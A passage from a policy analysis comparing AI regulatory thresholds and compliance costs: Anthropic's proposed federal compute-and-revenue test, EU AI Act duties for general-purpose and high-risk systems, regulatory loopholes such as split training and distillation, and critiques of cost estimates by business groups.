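Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower line in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June and written mainly for the US federal government. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $500 million would rise with inflation, unlike the revenue line in the state laws. In a public summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic repeated the size test and said the rules should apply "only" to models and companies that meet it.

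On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would require outside evaluations and override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the compute line the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but said the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

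Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that smaller firms and independent developers would have to meet rules designed for the most advanced systems, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the cost more easily, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). According to the article, the leading models are at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25.

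Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer the frontier. A company can reach it for about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. But whether the bill would cover those start-ups depends on whether the October draft kept the size test from June.

The public statements do not establish whether the draft kept the framework's size test. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, calling the draft a "translation" of the framework's ideas into legislative language. The test therefore probably survived, but Cimino added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Huxiu named only five companies that would qualify, but it took the test from the June framework because it believed the full text of the draft was not yet public. EconoTimes' account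 of Sacks's argument does not mention a size test.

If the draft kept the test, Sacks's claim is greatly exaggerated. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model at 10^25 FLOP, or even 10^26, and have no duties under the bill. The law would apply only once the company reached $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and few people would call that small. The framework does not define AI-derived revenue, so a software company that adds an AI feature to an existing product might not know how much of its income counts. If the draft dropped the test, Sacks's objection is strong, and it would get stronger each year as computing became cheaper.

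The table applies the different tests to four imaginary developers. The two start-ups each spend less than $1 billion a year on research.

| Developer | California and New York | Anthropic's June test | 10^25 FLOP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, $40 million revenue, model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | No duties | All duties |
| Start-up, $40 million revenue, model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties | No duties | All duties |
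| Laboratory with no revenue, $2 billion research budget, model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties | All duties | All duties |
| Company with $2 billion AI revenue, model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | All duties | All duties |

Anthropic's June test would burden the start-ups less than current state law does, despite its lower compute line. If Congress adopted it and overrode the state laws, a start-up with a model above 10^26 FLOP would be freed from even the basic duties it has now. The test would add to the burden on well-funded laboratories that have little revenue yet and on large companies whose models are some way behind the best.

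Both sides have a financial interest. Venture capitalists gain when the start-ups they fund avoid compliance costs. Anthropic would fall under any of these tests, so a lower threshold would not add to its costs but could raise those of companies catching up with it. Huxiu makes this argument about the draft, calling compliance an expensive ticket that later entrants would have to buy.

AI safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the draft was too weak, especially on the government's power to block dangerous models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic soon promised changes. Cimino's statement addressed four criticisms, none of which concerned the compute line.

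### Regulating by revenue or by company

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in many AI start-ups, has favored revenue thresholds. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, and its accountants already measure it. Training compute is a poor guide, because a start-up can spend most of its investors' money on one large training run and have little left for compliance. A fixed compute threshold also becomes cheaper to reach as computing prices fall, while a revenue threshold does not.

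But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory can build a powerful model before it sells anything, and a developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover the richest of these laboratories. California's law does not, but its legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Exempting these companies saves them money, possibly at the expense of accident victims.

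In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued more broadly that the law should single out companies rather than models, for instance by how much they spend on AI research and development. One reason they gave is that training compute is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do, since developers can also improve results by having a model compute for longer when it answers. Another is that many of the risks come from how a company operates. For example, thieves may steal its models, or its staff may use a dangerous model before anyone outside knows it exists.

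SB 53 and RAISE already regulate large developers partly as companies, since their safety frameworks must cover security, internal use and the company's own decision-making. But these duties apply only if a company trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a very large company could avoid them by staying just below that figure. A test based only on research spending would remove this option, though companies might then try to classify that spending as something else.

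### Ways around the line

The simplest way to avoid these duties is to stay under the compute line, but both laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore add only 5 × 10^24 over the life of the model before it crosses the line. Staying under makes no sense for a company competing at 10^27 FLOP, which would give up 90% of its computing to save a few million dollars a year. It is more attractive to a company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26. Neither statute expressly requires developers to disclose how much computing they used, so outsiders would often have to estimate it.

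Two companies could also split the training. Suppose one trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to an unrelated company, which trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but neither company used more than 10^26. Both laws define a frontier developer by the computing that the "person" has used, so on a literal reading neither company is one. A regulator could argue that the second company must count the original run, because the definition of a frontier model includes it. If the companies split the training deliberately, a New York regulator could also cite that state's definition of a person, which includes a "group of persons acting in concert".

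Regulators could close this gap by making every company count the computing it inherited. But a small firm that downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adapted it for medical records would then become a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning. The literal reading protects such firms but allows splitting.

A company can't avoid the revenue test by splitting into subsidiaries, because both laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control. Under the same rule, a start-up with almost no sales becomes a large frontier developer if it has a model above the compute line and a big company buys it.

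Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to cover with a compute rule. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of text from a leading model. At $10 per million tokens, the text costs $100,000. Using the earlier approximation of six operations per parameter per token, the training takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs about $8,000 and is less than a thousandth of even the 10^25 line. The new model can acquire some of the leading model's abilities, though it won't match it in everything. On the plain wording of both laws, the compute used to train the leading model does not count toward the new model's total.

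The stronger model's developer pays to train and test it. A company that copies the model's abilities through distillation avoids those costs and may not reproduce its safeguards. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would watch for unauthorized distillation and have a way to report it to the government and to one another. The framework also suggests that legislators may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do.

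Neither law exempts foreign developers. Publishing a model's parameters counts as deploying it, so a foreign company that releases an open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP in New York has the same duties as an American one. A state can collect fines from a foreign company that has offices or customers in the United States, but it has little power over one that only posts files online. American firms that host or use those files are not frontier developers, so they don't have to comply in the foreign company's place. The duties add so little to the cost of serving each customer that American developers are unlikely to lose many customers to such models because of these two laws. But if an accident involves a foreign model whose developer ignored the rules, the victims may have nobody they can practically sue.

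## Europe's general-purpose model rules: foreign suppliers and firms that modify models

The European Union's AI Act has much lower compute thresholds than the laws of California and New York, and it has no revenue test. It also applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer a model in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The statutory burden falls on the provider, which is the company that puts the model on the European market. Most of the largest providers are American.

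### What providers must do

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That much computing costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour, the price used above for California's threshold.

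Providers must document their models for regulators and downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes further duties for models that may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm such as a biological attack or a loss of human control. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or about $14 million of computing. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

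The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under the California and New York laws but has the full set of duties under the EU rules.

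Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which probably means more legal work.

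The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand information, examine models, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €300 million for a provider with €10 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or 75% of turnover, for one with €20 million.

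The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 after several security incidents involving AI agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a company with large European sales, losing that market could cost more than the fine.

On 24 August the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Soares reports that in July the office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a little over two for each of those companies. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 EU budget. European taxpayers therefore pay for supervision,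 whereas New York charges its large developers for it.

Far fewer companies have the heavier duties. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 12 developers have probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Seven are American and one is European. The count is worldwide, so it may include developers that don't offer their models in Europe. It will tend to grow as computing gets cheaper.

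### The choices open to a foreign supplier

Providers from outside the EU have one duty that European providers don't, which is to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Regulators can deal with the representative instead of the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the law must resign and tell the AI Office why, so the role involves more than receiving mail for a company with no European office. If the service costs €50,000 a year, the expense would be negligible for OpenAI but would equal 5% of European revenue for a company that sells €1 million a year there.

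The other costs depend on what the provider already does. CSIS finds that American and European rules have converged on safety frameworks, risk assessments, risk reduction and public disclosure, so a large American developer that complies with California's law has already done much of the work Europe requires. It must still add the copyright policy, the training-data summary, the documents for downstream developers, and an assessment of risks that American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. A Chinese developer that has never published a safety framework has more to do.

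A foreign supplier can meet European rules everywhere, make a separate European version, launch late in Europe, or stay out. Suppose compliance costs €6 million a year and a separate version costs €30 million, including compliance. The table shows the first-year profit from Europe for a large supplier that would earn €200 million there without the rules and a small one that would earn €4 million.

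| Choice | Large supplier | Small supplier |
|---|---|---|
| One global standard | €194 million | −€2 million |
| Separate European version | €170 million | −€26 million |
| Same model, three months late | €144 million | −€3 million |
| No launch | €0 | €0 |

The large supplier does best with one global standard. A separate version would be worthwhile only if meeting European rules elsewhere cost it more than €24 million a year in lost sales, which documents and safety tests are unlikely to do. With a global standard, users in other countries also benefit from tests done for Europe. The small supplier stays out of the European market, so customers there have one fewer option.

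Legal risk can make delaying a launch worthwhile. If an immediate launch carried a 20% chance of a €300 million fine, the expected cost would be €60 million, while waiting three months to remove that risk would cost the large supplier €50 million in profit. Clear guidance from the Commission could therefore bring some launches forward without changing suppliers' legal obligations.

### Does the law weigh most on American firms?

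Nagrath, writing for ITIF, a think tank whose donors include large technology companies, argues that it does. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. In Germany, more than 76% of companies that use AI rely on American models and 2% on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American firms will therefore pay most of the compliance costs, and Nagrath fears that Chinese firms can spend the money they save on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

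A rule that applies to everyone who supplies a market will fall mainly on foreign firms if they supply most of it. If American firms made 95% of the sales and paid 95% of the costs, they would pay the same amount per euro of sales as their rivals. Because the costs are mostly fixed, the large American firms probably pay less per euro, and small suppliers bear the heaviest burden relative to their sales, including any Chinese firm trying to enter the European market. A Chinese firm that stays out avoids the cost but gives up the sales.

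Nagrath's objection to the fines is stronger. They are based on a company's worldwide turnover, including businesses that have nothing to do with AI. The maximum for breaching the general-purpose model rules is 3% of turnover, not the 7% she cites, which applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, and Nagrath puts its annual AI revenue at $13 billion. A 3% fine would be about $8.5 billion, which is still 65% of its worldwide AI revenue and probably more than it earns from AI in Europe. The same formula would apply to a diversified European company, but few such companies are in this market.

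Europeans could also pay if the United States retaliates. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". If he responded to a fine under the AI Act with tariffs, European exporters and their American customers would bear some of the cost of enforcement.

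### Late launches and European customers

Several AI products reached Europe late or not at all before the AI Act's model duties took effect.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy regulator objected to training on users' posts |
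| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Withheld | Unpredictable regulation |

The evidence that regulation delayed a launch is best for Bard and Meta AI, because the Irish data protection authority confirmed that it had raised concerns. Apple said the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to work with rivals' products, could force it to weaken users' security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took this as an admission that the delayed features would harm competition. Meta's complaint about Llama was vaguer, and reports at the time traced it to privacy law. These companies had a reason to blame regulation, since announcing a delay puts pressure on lawmakers. They might have staggered their launches anyway, to save computing capacity or translate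 the product.

None of these cases is good evidence of the AI Act's cost. OpenAI's video generator Sora came out in December 2024 and reached both the EU and the UK about eleven weeks later, although the UK has no equivalent of the Act. The reasons companies gave for delays mostly concerned older laws, though they may have slowed down in anticipation of the new duties. US policy can also limit access. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as CSIS notes.

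Late access probably harms Europeans more than higher prices do. Suppose a provider spent €10 million a year on compliance and recovered all of it from €2 billion in European sales. Its prices would rise by 0.5%, or ten cents on a €20 monthly subscription. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because most of the costs are fixed.

Suppose the product is worth €30 a month to a subscriber, who gains €10 a month after paying for it. A three-month delay costs that subscriber €30, as much as the price increase would cost over 25 years. If the subscriber can use a slightly worse rival in the meantime and loses only €2 a month, the delay costs €6, as much as the price increase would cost over five years. So the effect on European customers depends mainly on whether the Act delays or prevents launches.

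### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Most companies that build products on someone else's model do not become model providers, though separate rules may apply if they sell products for high-risk uses such as hiring. A company that modifies a model substantially can become a provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a modification that uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. A company that exceeds this threshold must document its changes and summarize the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company also takes on the heavier duties that apply to such models.

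Suppose a company that sells software to hospitals adapts the model from the earlier example, which has 100 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The line is then at 2 × 10^24. At six operations per parameter per token, training the model further on 1 billion tokens of medical text takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP,

which costs about $800 and is a ten-thousandth of the original computing. To become a provider, the company would have to train on about 3.3 trillion tokens, at a cost of roughly $2.8 million. Very few companies that customize a model do anything on this scale.

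The threshold is much lower if the company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the guidelines then set it at a third of 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $46,000. In this example, a supplier's secrecy can therefore subject a customer to duties at a sixtieth of the computing that would otherwise trigger them. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

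This test protects small companies, but the computing used for a change is a poor guide to its danger. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that downstream developers can add dangerous abilities or remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. An $800 modification could teach a model to answer questions about chemical weapons that its maker had trained it to refuse. If three unrelated companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30% to the computing used so far, the final model would have taken 2.2 times as much computing as the original, and none of the three would be a provider.

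Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, but Williams and colleagues warn that these developers are numerous and varied and may not know enough about the original model to test it well. Governments could instead require the model's maker to guard against dangerous modifications. This would limit the paperwork to a few rich companies, but those companies might restrict what customers can change. The hospital software company would then pay no compliance costs, but it might have a worse product or none at all. Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

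Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now and some duties on model makers, with direct rules for downstream developers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This also seems a sensible way to distribute costs, provided that regulators count the modifications that rules deter among those costs. Current law gives downstream developers some help by entitling them to information about the models they build on and letting them complain to the European Commission about providers that break the rules. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how to complain.

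A developer can try to avoid the Act by barring European use in its license, as Meta did for the Llama models in the table. Under the guidelines, a company that ignores such a ban and sells a product in Europe that uses the model counts as the model's provider. That company must then meet the provider's duties, though it may not have access to the training records it needs to comply.

### The open-source exemption

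Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documents for regulators and downstream developers, and foreign ones do not need a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters and let anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so a Chinese company that releases an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in Europe must normally meet all the duties.

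*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how strictly regulators should define "open", using a game between a model maker and a specialist who adapts the model. The regulator first sets the degree of openness, θ, from 0 to 1, that earns an exemption, and the regulatory cost, p, for a model that falls short. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue. The maker then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

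Opening the model means giving up some of the maker's revenue and spending money on documentation and safe release. In return, the maker gains reputation and saves on hosting, because users run the model themselves. It keeps the model closed if

p < θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁,

where δ is the maker's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputational gain from openness, and c is the cost of hosting. The model's performance is α₀ before the specialist improves it and α₁ afterwards, and revenue equals α₁.

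Suppose the model brings in €100 million, the maker's share is 90%, the reputational gain is 10%, hosting costs 5%, and the specialist's improvements are negligible. Without regulation, the maker earns €85 million from a closed model. A regulatory cost of €50 million on closed models would reduce that to €35 million.

| Openness required for the exemption | Maker's profit if it qualifies | Maker's profit if it stays closed | Choice |
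|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | €50 million | €35 million | Opens the model |
| 0.4 | €15 million | €35 million | Stays closed |

Here the stricter definition leads to a less open model. The maker pays €50 million and the specialist gets no better access. Qiu and colleagues also find cases where regulation helps. A well-chosen threshold can make both companies better off when the original model is weak, because the specialist improves it a lot. If the original model is strong, openness can shift profit from the maker to the specialist.

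The model assumes that fully opening a product costs the maker as much as the unimproved product would earn. This seems high, and it helps explain why makers of strong models keep them closed. The model also leaves out competing model makers and the safety risks of open release. The AI Act's exemption saves a provider some documentation and perhaps a representative's fee, which is far less than half its revenue. If the model's main result is right, this saving is too small to persuade a company with a valuable closed model to open it, so the exemption mostly benefits developers who would have released their models anyway.

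## Europe's high-risk rules: testing and paperwork for makers of AI applications

Besides its rules for models, the AI Act has rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These include tools for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Whether a system is high-risk depends on how customers use it, not on how much computing went into it or how much its maker earns, so the rules can apply to a start-up with three employees. The duties for hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027, so every figure for their cost is a forecast.

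### One hiring tool

A hypothetical company has 20 employees and €2 million in yearly revenue. Its only product ranks job applicants and is built on a large developer's model. The company sells it to 100 employers for €20,000 a year each. Under the Act, the company is the system's provider and the employers are its deployers.

The company needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. This cost arises once per firm because the same procedures will cover one high-risk tool or several.

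The company does most of the other work once for each tool. It has to identify how the tool could harm people, for instance by ranking women lower than equally qualified men, and reduce those risks. It must check its data for errors and bias, test the tool's accuracy and security, make it keep logs, and design it so that a person can overrule it. The company records all this in technical documentation and then does a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Some high-risk systems need an outside body to do this check, but the maker of a hiring tool can do it alone. A substantial redesign can force the company to repeat much of the work.

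After launch, the company must monitor the tool's performance and report serious incidents. Each new customer also adds some cost, because someone has to negotiate the contract, explain the tool's limits and answer questions about its rankings.

### What the supplier and the employer pay

An application maker can't document a model it did not train, so it needs help from the model's supplier. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act this summer, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide. It also added fines for breaking this duty, but it does not set a price for the help. A large model developer can write one set of documents for thousands of customers, so its cost per customer is small, and it could still charge for any further help.

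Employers also push costs toward the toolmaker. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that buyers increasingly demand warranties that a tool complies with the Act. A warranty is worth little if the vendor cannot pay a claim, so a cautious employer may choose a bigger vendor.

Employers bear some costs whatever the contract says, including the cost of meeting their duty to have trained staff oversee the tool. If a recruiter who costs €40 an hour spends two hours a week checking the tool's rankings, the employer pays about €4,000 a year, a fifth of the tool's price. Across 100 customers, the total is about €400,000 a year, more than most estimates of what the toolmaker would spend.

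An employer could avoid buying a compliant tool by pasting job applications into a general chatbot. Because this is a high-risk use, the employer would legally become the provider and take on all the duties described above. The chatbot's maker can avoid having to help with those duties by stating clearly that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. But regulators would rarely find out about such use, which may be the easiest way around the rules. Moving the software abroad would not avoid them, because the Act also covers foreign providers whose systems produce results for use in the EU.

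### Why the estimates range from €10,000 to €600,000

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that the high-risk duties would cost a company that already follows standard business procedures a maximum of around €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats these figures but states that "there are no reliable calculations for compliance costs", because most of the Act does not yet apply.

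The study the Commission ordered for its assessment put the cost higher, at €29,277 a year for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17%, according to Wu and Liu's *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023). The gap is much larger for the quality management system. Commission staff left out its cost because they believed most makers of AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank behind the study, estimated that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000, roughly CEPS's highest setup figure plus a year of maintenance. CEPS objected that only a company with no such system would pay the full amount.

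The table applies these assumptions to the imaginary company's first year, with €300 added for each of its 100 customers.

| Cost | Has a quality system, Commission's figure | Has none, CEPS's high figures |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | €0 | €330,000 |
| The tool itself | €10,000 | €29,000 |
| 100 customers | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Total | €40,000 | €389,000 |
| Share of revenue | 2% | 19% |

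So the dispute is mostly about what the company has already done. A medical device manufacturer probably has a quality management system, while a young software company may not.

Competitors also have to support their customers, so the company can probably pass on most of the €300. The other €359,000 is fixed. To recover it in a year, the company would have to charge each customer €3,590 more, while a rival with 5,000 customers and the same fixed costs would have to charge only €72 more. Spreading the setup cost over several years would reduce this gap but not eliminate it. The small company's owners would bear most of the cost, sell the business or shut it down.

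*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that argues for postponing the rules, gives higher figures. It claims that a company with 50 workers that puts AI in regulated products, such as machines and medical devices, would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

Mills attributes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission but does not name a document. The range does not appear in the AI Act section of the Commission's 2025 working document. Mills applies it to systems already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules, so it may come from the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a paper on medical devices. Those rules do not normally cover hiring tools, so the range is a poor guide to what our imaginary company would pay.

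Cost estimates for the whole economy depend on how many AI systems count as high-risk. The Commission assumed 5% to 15%. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, countered that the sectors involved make up as much as 35% of the European economy. But that figure doesn't measure the share of AI systems that are high-risk, because those sectors also use systems that are unlikely to count, such as a hospital's program for ordering bed linen.

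### Chatbots as compliance officers

An example from California shows how rough such estimates are. The state's privacy agency wrote rules that require companies to assess privacy risks and to let people opt out of having software make important decisions about them. After talking to people in industry, the economists who prepared the official estimate settled on 120 hours per company for the first year of risk assessments, or $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour.

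In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Claude's and Grok's estimates ranged from 400 to 580 hours for the first year. ChatGPT's estimate was 90 to 250 hours, a range that includes the official figure.

This is weak evidence that the official figure is too low. A chatbot playing a compliance officer has no time sheets to consult, so it produces a plausible number based on its training text, which includes many warnings from law firms and consultants who sell compliance services. Claude and Grok may agree because they learned from similar text. For a proposed federal reporting rule that officials expected to take 333 hours, the chatbots' answers were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. A better test would be to ask chatbots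 about older rules whose actual costs are known and compare their answers with those costs.

Rinehart's point about wages is stronger. A small company may have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which raises the cost of 120 hours of work to $17,760. An analyst could estimate the cost of the same duty at $5,000 or $86,000, depending on the hours and wages assumed.

His ten-year totals appear to be ten times too high. The official estimate for risk assessments is $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. At his discount rate of 2%, these costs add up to about $450 million to $700 million over ten years, but he reports $4 billion to $7 billion.

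Official estimates of paperwork can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a review by the US Government Accountability Office that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

### The PerceptIn story

*America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Fortune, 2026), a commentary by members of the law firm Dentons, reports that the self-driving vehicle start-up PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI rules, paid more than $344,000 per project, and later went out of business.

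The story comes from the 2023 article by Wu and Liu, PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive, but the $10,000 and $344,000 figures measure different things. The $10,000 was the budget for one pilot project in a European city. Officials there asked for a plan covering 40 risky scenarios, and each answer led to more questions. The work took 400 person-days instead of 20 and cost $200,000. The $344,000 is the average compliance cost of a deployment project, compared with about $150,000 for research and development.

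None of the cases that Wu and Liu describe happened in the United States. In China, PerceptIn spent $300,000 a year on testing because no official test existed. In Japan, it spent $500,000 over two years, partly on a marketing campaign to win the government's confidence. All of this happened before the AI Act became law, and it concerned vehicles that could run people over. The article appeared almost three years before PerceptIn closed, so it does not show that AI rules put the company out of business.

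PerceptIn's story shows that vague rules can be expensive. The company overspent mostly because it couldn't tell what would satisfy officials. A published standard might have reduced its costs even if it had required the same level of safety. However, this is one company's account of its own costs, and it is of little use for estimating what compliance would cost for a hiring tool.

### The US Chamber's job losses

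Crenshaw and Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, projected what would happen if Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring applied to the whole country. They estimated that it could slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs. They also gave a much higher estimate of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP lost by 2030.

The higher figure depends on a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, that the law would lower productivity by 1%. The Chamber's economic model estimates how such a decline would affect employment, but it cannot show that the law would cause the decline. A 1% decline would be large. Europe's privacy law covers far more of what companies do than Colorado's law, yet Demirer and colleagues found that it raised variable costs by less than 1% even in software, though they left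 out fixed costs.

The state and national projections are also hard to reconcile. The Institute expects Colorado, which has about 2% of American jobs, to lose 40,000 jobs. The same rate of loss nationwide would come to about 2 million, not the projected 713,000. The projections also treat slower adoption of AI as bad for employment, but it could save some jobs where employers use AI to replace staff.

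Crenshaw and Richards also warn that California's privacy rules could burden the 29.2 million small businesses outside the state, including local coffee shops. California's official assessment counted only 52,326 businesses covered by its privacy law, and very few of them are likely to be coffee shops.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Member state governments approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for hiring tools would have begun.

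| High-risk systems | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened mainly because the Act's supporting institutions were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for writing the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance, and many governments were late in naming regulators. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites both problems.

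The Commission estimated that waiting for standards would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year. It based this on a survey that asked 44 companies how much more they would spend without standards, from which it calculated an average increase of 34%. The published percentages imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered this question, and 40% of those gave no figure. The average is 34% only if those companies are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, it would be about 57%.

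Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption predates the delay, which extends it to hiring tools launched over another 16 months. A company that launches in November 2027 could postpone costs that a competitor launching in January 2028 must pay at once. The earlier company would then have a reason to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make its tool fairer. Job applicants would suffer any discrimination that testing would have prevented.

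### What small and mid-sized firms gained

The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies (fewer than 250 employees) and "small mid-caps" (fewer than 750) use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Small and medium-sized companies can also simplify parts of their quality management system, the most expensive item in the table above, but only if they have no partner or linked companies. Our hiring start-up would not qualify if a large software company owned 30% of it.

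The expected savings for mid-caps are modest. The Commission assumed that simpler documents would save each company €2,000 a year, and multiplied this by 1,250 companies to get €2.5 million. But its stated assumptions were that 41% of 38,000 mid-caps use AI, a third of those develop it, and a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. That makes only about 520 companies and a saving of about €1 million.

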